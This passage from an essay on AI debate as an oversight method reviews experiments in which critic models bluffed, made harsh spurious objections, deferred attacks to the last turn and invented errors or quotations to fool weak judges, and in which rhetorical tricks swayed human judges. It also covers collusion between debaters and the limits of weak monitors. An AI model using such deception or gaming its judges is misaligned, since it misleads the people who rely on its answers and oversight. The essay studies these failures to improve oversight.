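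Letting the solver reply helped the weakened judge pay more attention to the mathematics, and the solver became nearly as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. The solver also learned to use capital letters and make accusations in its replies. With the stronger judge, a reply added nothing, which is consistent with what Elasky and colleagues found about rebuttals. Replies seem most useful when the critic has learned to bluff and the judge cannot easily detect it.

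A further test suggests that persuading the judge is harder than finding the error. The researchers trained a critic with rewards based on the true answers. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for that, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were either too erratic to learn from or too hard to change.

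Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by another team, which also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The solver became more accurate there too, but the judge became less reliable because the critic learned to make spurious objections. It called solutions incomplete or inadequate in harsh, emotive language whether or not they were correct. In a version with four turns, the critic learned to first agree that the solution seemed correct, then attack it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer answer. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

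The critic faced no penalty for attacking a sound solution, much as people who sent false reports to curl faced almost none. Kenton and colleagues point out that the other team used easier problems, which its model could mostly solve before training, and tightly limited how much the model could reason. The judge's strength is probably also part of the explanation, since Kenton and colleagues' own critic bluffed when they weakened the judge.

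In another test with the weakened judge, Kenton and colleagues instructed the critic to mislead. It invented arithmetic errors and the judge believed them, but the solver's accuracy still rose about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. A misleading critic may therefore be good enough if developers want only a better solver and discard the critic after training, but it is not if people will rely on the critic's objections, or its silence, to decide which answers to trust.

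### People as judges

Two studies from October 2026 tested debate on people, and their titles suggest opposite conclusions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 507 people's decisions about little-known developments in science and technology. In the main debate condition, each person chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debater defending the false statement had to argue consistently from a broader false belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

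Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent after a debate. Among people who instead heard from a single consultant, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The result for debate is encouraging but less certain than the total of 507 people suggests. They were split across five conditions, and judging from the reported percentages, only about 90 were in the main debate condition. That group started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, so part of its improvement may have been a return toward chance. With so few people, its final score of 57.6 percent is not clearly better than guessing. However, people in two other conditions who read a debate before discussing it also improved, by 4 and 11 points, although neither gain was statistically reliable alone.

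Confidence was a useful guide to which verdicts to trust. Among people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after a debate, 74 percent were right, compared with 61 percent of everyone in the same pool.

AI judges gained little overall. When the researchers did not assign them beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, which could be due to chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Carro and colleagues suggest that the models already knew many of the facts from their training, so debate added little. The AI judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment could not have known the hidden stories, so they had more to gain.

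Other studies have found AI judges more capable. In Rahman and colleagues' study, AI judges were 69.8 percent accurate on the COVID-19 claims, about the same as people, and 78.5 percent accurate when given personas based on people's backgrounds and beliefs.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether the style of an argument can change a verdict. They had 369 people each read an AI debate about a detective story and decide which of two suspects was guilty. In most of the debates, one side tried to sway readers by anchoring them on an early piece of information, slipping in logical fallacies, using needless jargon or writing at greater length.

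On average, the tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them. They were applied equally to debaters who accused the real culprit and those who accused an innocent suspect, so the shift reflects the rhetoric rather than which side was right. Estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but the study was too small to confirm an effect for any single one.

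Only 30 percent of participants correctly identified which side was using a trick. Of those, 48 percent chose that side, compared with 63 percent of the other participants.

The order of speakers seemed to matter even more. Participants were right 63 percent of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41 percent when that debater spoke second. But there were only four stories and the order was fixed within each, so some of the difference may be because two of the stories were harder.

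The study's design probably made the tricks more effective than they would be in an ordinary debate. The researchers rewrote only one side's speeches and left the opponent's unchanged, so the opponent could not point out the trick. They also kept only debates in which the trick had swayed at least one of six AI judges and pushed none the other way. But the models were told to use particular tricks, and a model trained on human verdicts might discover more effective ones.

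The two studies are compatible because they made different comparisons. Carro and colleagues compared people's answers before and after a debate. Liu and colleagues compared debates with and without tricks, and did not measure how people would have done with a single adviser or no help. Debate can improve people's judgment on average and still reward tricks. As an illustration using figures from different tasks, if a debate raised accuracy to 57.6 percent and a trick used only by the dishonest side lowered it by 8.6 points, accuracy would be 49 percent, no better than guessing. If both sides used the trick, its effects might cancel out, but training would still reward both for using it.

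Liu and colleagues also read participants' explanations of their verdicts. Those who focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for those who did not. This fits Khan and colleagues' finding that judges did best when they saw quotations without argument around them. But better judges may look for physical evidence anyway, so the result does not prove that telling judges to focus on it would help.

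### Which experiments involve fabricated evidence

Most of these results concern a judge's ability to recognize a wrong answer, which can be based entirely on real evidence.

| Experiment | What the judge decided | Bearing on fabricated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | The answer to a question about a hidden story | Direct, but software identified the invented quotations |
| Rahman and colleagues | Whether a COVID-19 claim was true | Little; debaters had sources to cite, and the scores measure belief in the claim |
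| Elasky and colleagues | Whether a program, puzzle solution or mathematical answer was correct | None; tests wrong answers |
| Kenton and colleagues | Whether a mathematical answer was correct | Some; the scores measure wrong answers, but the critic invented quotations when the judge was weak |
| Carro and colleagues | Which of two factual statements was true | Little; debaters defended false statements, but the scores do not show who noticed an invention |
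| Liu and colleagues | Which suspect was guilty | None; the debaters' instructions forbade made-up facts |

None of these scores measures how often an opponent would expose fabricated evidence that no program had flagged. Researchers could measure this by planting invented quotations in a debater's speeches and hiding the verification labels from the judge. They could then count how many fakes the opponent reported, how many of those reports the judge believed, and how often the opponent called a genuine quotation fake.

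Debate's success at exposing wrong answers may carry over to fabricated evidence when the judge has something to check, but probably not when only the debater who made the claim has the records.

### Juries of judges

Several judges may do better than one if they make different mistakes. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo judge the same debate three times and took the majority verdict, which raised accuracy by 4 points. More votes did not raise it further. In consultancy, voting slightly reduced accuracy.

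Carro and colleagues found larger gains when they combined the verdicts of several people. Majority votes were right 43.1 percent of the time before the debate and 62.5 percent afterward. When they gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent, the highest final score in their human experiments. These figures come from regrouping answers people had given in other conditions, so they do not independently confirm that debate works.

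Human judges did not become more accurate after discussing a debate with each other. They were right 63.0 percent of the time before the discussion and 62.2 percent after. When judges instead discussed the debate with two AI models, their accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 percent, which could be chance.

To test AI juries, the researchers assigned true beliefs to some judges and false beliefs to others, so most panels started at around 50 percent accuracy. Voting among three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not reliably improve accuracy. When the copies had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent during the discussion. Judges in the minority switched to the majority's answer 54 percent of the time, while judges in the majority changed their answer only 5 percent of the time. Panels of seven did no better than panels of three.

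Panels that mixed different models benefited more from discussion. With seven judges drawn from five models, accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 percent during the discussion. Those judges also had different personas, so the experiment cannot show whether the mix of models or of personas was responsible. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in these panels.

A jury can reduce the effect of one judge's bias, but all its members read the same transcript. If a debater invents a quotation and the opponent misses it, adding judges will help only if at least one can consult the source.

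## Opposed parties or a neutral investigator: how far the court comparison holds

AI debate borrows from the courtroom the idea that each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. But courts in many countries rely less on the opposing parties and have an official look for the truth. Economists have compared the two arrangements for decades, and their conclusions depend heavily on whether the parties can fabricate evidence.

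### Who gathers the evidence and who tests it

In an adversarial procedure, such as an American civil trial, each side's lawyers gather their own evidence and test the other side's. In an inquisitorial procedure, an official directs the search. For the most serious crimes in France, an investigating judge must look for evidence both for and against the suspect. The judge can question witnesses and appoint experts without waiting for anyone to object. But if the judge trusts a fabricated document, the parties have fewer ways to investigate it themselves.

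Civil cases differ less than these labels suggest. According to Cavallini and Cirillo (2025), the main differences between continental European and American courts are what the parties do before trial, how they obtain evidence from each other, how involved the judge is, and how the court examines witnesses. They consider it a mistake to say that the European courts differ by gathering facts in an inquisitorial way. In a German civil case, for example, the parties allege the facts and name the witnesses, but the judge does most of the questioning and usually chooses the expert.

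### The economic case for opposed parties

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked when a decision maker can learn the truth from people who want to influence the decision. They assumed these people can withhold facts but cannot lie. Sanchirico (2001), in *Relying on the Information of Interested—and Potentially Dishonest—Parties*, illustrates their argument with a number between one and ten. The true number is three, and a party wants the judge to think it is as high as possible. The party may report any range that contains three, such as two to five. If the judge announces she will assume the lowest number in the range, the party's best choice is a range that starts at three, so the judge learns the truth.

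This works without an opponent, but the judge has to know what to ask about and treat vague answers with suspicion. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can make up for a judge's lack of knowledge and skepticism if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, because one side then wants to reveal what the other wants to hide.

Dewatripont and Tirole (1999), in *Advocates*, compared one investigator who gathers evidence for both sides with two advocates who each gather it for one side. They assumed that pay can depend on the decision but not directly on the evidence, because it is hard to specify in advance what good evidence would look like.

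Suppose a court can rule for A, rule for B, or leave things as they are. A search for evidence on either side costs $1,000 and succeeds 30 percent of the time. The court rules for a side only if it has evidence for that side and none for the other. An investigator who searches on one side produces a ruling for A or B 30 percent of the time. Searching on both sides raises this to only 42 percent, because two successful searches cancel out. The investigator therefore needs a reward of at least $8,333 per ruling to make the second search worthwhile, an average of $3,500 for $2,000 worth of work. If each side has its own advocate instead, each advocate wins 21 percent of the time. A reward of $4,762 per win covers an advocate's costs, and the court pays the two advocates a combined average of $2,000.

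The advocates in Dewatripont and Tirole's model produce verifiable evidence. If they could fabricate it, the $4,762 that motivates them to search would also tempt them to invent a finding when the search fails. The single investigator would face the same temptation, but no opponent would gain by exposing the invention.

### What changes when the parties can fabricate

In Sanchirico's example, a party who can lie reports that the number is exactly ten, so the judge's rule no longer reveals anything. Sanchirico suggests that evidence can still be useful if producing it costs more for people who have broken the rules.

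In his example, a regulation costs a firm $100,000 to follow. The regulator will fine the firm $130,000 unless it presents a certain kind of evidence, which costs $20,000 to produce if the firm has complied and $140,000 if it hasn't. A firm that has broken the rule would rather pay the fine than produce the evidence. Compliance therefore saves the firm $110,000 at the hearing, more than the $100,000 it costs to comply. But if new software cut the cost of faking the evidence below $120,000, the firm would do better to break the rule and fake it. Chatbots have similarly made it almost free to invent legal citations.

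Emons and Fluet, in *Accuracy Versus Falsification Costs*, studied a dispute over an amount of money in which both parties know the correct figure. Either can distort it, but the cost rises with the square of the distortion, for instance because expert witnesses charge more the further they stray from the truth. A party who testifies alone distorts the figure by one unit. If the judge hears both parties and averages their figures, each extra dollar of distortion moves the award by only 50 cents, so each party distorts by half a unit. Together they spend half as much on distortion as the single party would.

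The judge in this model reaches the correct figure either way, because she knows how much each party will distort it. If one party testifies first and the other can respond, both may tell the truth, since an exaggeration by the first would provoke one from the second. But both may still exaggerate. Emons and Fluet left out penalties for perjury because perjury cases are very rare.

These results give some support to using opposed parties, but they depend on the judge knowing how much it costs to fabricate evidence. If fabrication cost half as much, each party would distort twice as much, and a judge who didn't realize this about one of them would correct too little. The correction also works only for exaggerated amounts, because the judge makes it by subtracting, and an invented court case has no amount to subtract from.

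Vaccari (2022), in *Competition in Signaling*, reached a less favorable result for a judge who must choose between two options. The parties tell the truth when the right choice is very clear, but in closer cases they sometimes misreport, and the judge can choose wrongly. In an earlier model by Shin (1998), nobody could fabricate evidence, and hearing opposed parties was always better than having the judge investigate. Vaccari showed that when the parties can misreport at a cost, the judge may do better by investigating, if the investigation is likely enough to produce accurate information.

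*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) also found that neither system is always better. The parties know more about the dispute, but an ideal investigator is neutral. Giving opponents more ways to attack each other does not necessarily improve the court's decisions. *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination* (Fluet and Lanzi) modeled a cross-examiner who tries to persuade the court that the other side is withholding something, and found that without appropriate safeguards, cross-examination made the court's decisions worse.

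### Laboratory comparisons

Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000) compared adversarial and inquisitorial procedures in an experiment with mock disputes that depended on a hidden fact. In the adversarial version the parties questioned each other, while in the inquisitorial version the judge asked the questions. The judge's questions were better at bringing out the damaging fact when only one party knew anything about it, but the adversarial version did better when the other party had some hint of it.

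This suggests that an opponent is most useful when it knows enough to ask the right question. A lawyer with a list of the other side's citations knows enough, but the British subpostmasters did not, because Fujitsu held the records that could have told them what to ask.

Guerra, Massenot and colleagues (2022) knew of only four earlier experimental works comparing the systems. These measured whether relevant information came out and whether decisions were accurate, but not trial costs, settlements or deterrence. The experiments are only indirect evidence about fabrication, because revealing a fact that someone has hidden is a different task from exposing one that someone has invented.

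### Punishing a lawyer and training a model

Courts fine or embarrass people who can foresee the penalty and want to avoid it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that incentives such as performance pay are hard to apply to AI agents, which would first need some notion of self-interest. It adds that the problem with AI agents is often incompetence, which such incentives do not address. The threat of a fine can prompt a lawyer to look up a citation, but it doesn't help a chatbot tell a real case from an invented one.

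Debate, however, does not depend on a model fearing a penalty, because developers use the results to train the model so that whatever won becomes more common. This training can also make a model more competent, as it did for the mathematics solver that Kenton and colleagues trained. It affects every copy of the model, whereas other lawyers learn from a fine only if they hear about it. But if a fabrication wins, training makes fabrication more common in every copy too.

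*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) studies how to set rewards for AI systems whose preferences and abilities are unknown. It defines a system's "preferences" as either its rewards or a convenient description of consistent behavior, so the analysis does not require the system to have desires like a person's. Unlike a payment to a lawyer or auditor, a training reward can be as large as the designer likes and need not cost money.

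One of their results concerns a weak AI monitor that chooses a reward scheme for a stronger AI system. In a simple model, the stronger system has to match its action to a fact that the monitor cannot see. The designer can offer the monitor a set of schemes that leads to the correct action, even without knowing the monitor's own bias. But the monitor must be able to tell what the stronger system is biased toward, perhaps by reading its reasoning.

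Bergemann and colleagues also assume that AI systems can hide their abilities but cannot fake them, comparing proof of an ability to certificates "that can be withheld but not counterfeited". This is reasonable for a test that requires solving a difficult problem, since a system must solve it to pass. But Milgrom and Roberts made the same kind of assumption, and it fails for a system that reports the results of an experiment it never ran.

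### Equal skill and unequal access

Demougin and Deffains (2008), in *The Inquisitorial and the Adversarial Procedure in a Criminal Court Setting*, found that a given level of justice always costs society less under the adversarial system. But that system can also lead to large inequalities, because a rich party can afford a better investigation than a poor one. An inquisitorial system can avoid this because the state controls all the spending.

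AI debate can avoid it too, by using two copies of one model with the same computing budget. But evenly matched debaters still make mistakes. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, most debaters were from a university debate team, and both sides could read the whole story. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 percent after hearing a single consultant. When judges were wrong after a debate, the debater defending the correct answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence in 46 percent of cases.

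Michael and colleagues expect more skilled debaters to make fewer of these mistakes, but even a skilled debater needs access to the evidence. If one copy ran an experiment and the other sees only the first copy's report, their access is as unequal as that of Fujitsu and a subpostmaster. Developers can fix this more easily than courts can, by giving both copies the same logs and files, but the fix works only if those records are genuine.

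### Copies with the same blind spots

Two lawyers may make different mistakes because they have different training and experience, but two copies of one model have had the same training. This matters less when a fabrication is deliberate. If a model deliberately invents a court case, its copy may well be able to tell that the case does not exist. If the model mistakes an invented case for a real one, its copy is likely to make the same mistake.

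Suppose a model recognizes 80 percent of the invented citations in its own brief and removes them before submitting it. An unrelated challenger that also recognizes 80 percent of invented citations might still catch most of the remaining fakes. An exact copy relying on the same knowledge would catch none, because the model has already removed every fake the copy could recognize. Real copies do not always give identical answers, so they would catch some.

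Using a different model should help, but perhaps less than hoped. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how often language models make the same mistakes, after adjusting for chance agreement. They found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. The *Noland* lawyer's failed check with three other companies' chatbots fits these findings, but it is weak evidence about what those chatbots could have caught with better instructions.

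Training can make the copies less alike, for instance by rewarding one of them only for finding errors. A shared blind spot also matters less if the challenger can look things up, such as by searching a database to check whether a case exists.

### Who would check the investigator?

One alternative to debate is a single AI system that looks for evidence on both sides and reports to a person. It would avoid the bluffing that comes with competition. But people would have to trust its report, and they need oversight because they don't know whether they can trust such systems. An investigating judge, by contrast, is a public official whose decisions others can appeal to people who can understand the evidence.

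Michael and colleagues offer some evidence of what happens when the single expert is unreliable. In their experiment, 52 percent of the judges' errors after consultancies occurred because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. The researchers expect this problem to grow as consultants become more skilled. Their experiment was deliberately harsh, since a developer would not train an investigator to argue for wrong answers. Still, Vaccari's case for investigation depends on how often an investigator produces accurate information, which is hard to estimate for an AI system whose honesty is in doubt.

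The objection is much weaker for a neutral checker with a narrow job. Programmers can inspect and test a program that compares quotations with a source, and the program does not need to judge who is right. German judges similarly appoint their own expert on a technical question but leave the parties to argue about the rest.

### Rules of evidence for debaters

Even adversarial courts limit what the parties can present. Under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an American judge can exclude relevant evidence if its value is substantially outweighed by the danger of "unfair prejudice, confusing the issues, misleading the jury" or wasting time. Another rule excludes many statements made outside court, partly because the opponent cannot cross-examine the person who made them.

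AI debates could have rules similar to courts' rules of evidence. Developers could train debaters to avoid kinds of argument that often mislead people, or have a mediator remove such arguments before the judge sees them. Either might reduce the effect of the rhetorical tricks that swayed judges in experiments. A mediator could also act when the opponent does not object, whereas American courts mostly leave it to the opponent to invoke the rules.

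But courts developed these rules for human juries, and lawmakers may have been wrong about what misleads people. Some rules also serve purposes other than finding the truth. Attorney-client privilege, for example, protects the relationship between lawyers and clients even when it keeps useful evidence from the court. A similar privilege for AI debaters would make fabrications harder to expose.

### Cooperating debaters

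Debaters may not need to be opponents. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, point out that most theoretical work on debate is about whether an honest debater can win, not whether a model can learn to give correct answers by debating. In their model, the debaters do not know exactly how the judge evaluates arguments, never see the correct answers, and have to learn from the judge's verdicts.

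For some problems of this kind, opposed debaters cannot learn, but cooperating ones can after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperating debaters still raise objections, but only to help the judge reach the right conclusion, as a colleague playing devil's advocate might. Opposed debaters choose arguments to win, and these may not be the ones that teach them the most about the judge.

The result shows that such problems exist, but not that they are common. It also assumes that both debaters are trying to find the correct answer. Debate's rewards for exposing errors are meant for systems that might have other goals, and two such systems could cooperate to deceive the judge.

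Cooperation does not make up for an unreliable judge either. Lechner and colleagues describe problems that a cooperating pair could learn with at most *d* mistakes if the judge never erred. If the judge gives *k* wrong verdicts, the pair's mistakes grow at least in proportion to *d* times *k*. In ordinary machine learning from labeled examples, each wrong label does much less damage.

### When neither side wants to object

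Opposed parties expose a fabrication only if one of them benefits from doing so. English divorce law once gave many couples a reason to fabricate evidence together. Until 1937 adultery was almost the only ground for divorce, and a court would refuse a divorce if the spouses had colluded. A couple who both wanted to separate might arrange for the husband to spend a night at a hotel with a hired woman, so that a hotel employee could testify about it. Neither spouse would object, so the law relied on an outsider, a government lawyer called the King's Proctor, who could investigate and intervene before the divorce became final.

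The office still exists and has dealt with fabricated evidence more recently. In 2014 the High Court judge Sir James Munby threw out 180 divorce petitions, mostly from Italian couples, and voided the divorces that courts had already granted. Nearly all the petitions had given the same address in Maidenhead to show that an English court could hear the case, but the address was a mailbox. The petitions had gone to many courts, and the scheme came to light after an employee at one of them noticed the same address in two files.

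Mere carelessness by the parties can also harm people outside the dispute, for instance those who rely on an order like the one in the California dog-custody case. Courts can appoint someone to represent a child's interests or invite outsiders to submit arguments, but usually only when they already know that someone else's interests are at stake.

AI debaters compete to win, so they should usually challenge important fabrications, but neither gains from exposing one that does not affect the result. Suppose two systems debate which of two factory designs is cheaper, and one invents a pollution reading that has no bearing on the cost. The reading could go into the final report unchallenged, although it matters to people who live nearby. To catch it, someone would have to check claims that neither debater disputed.
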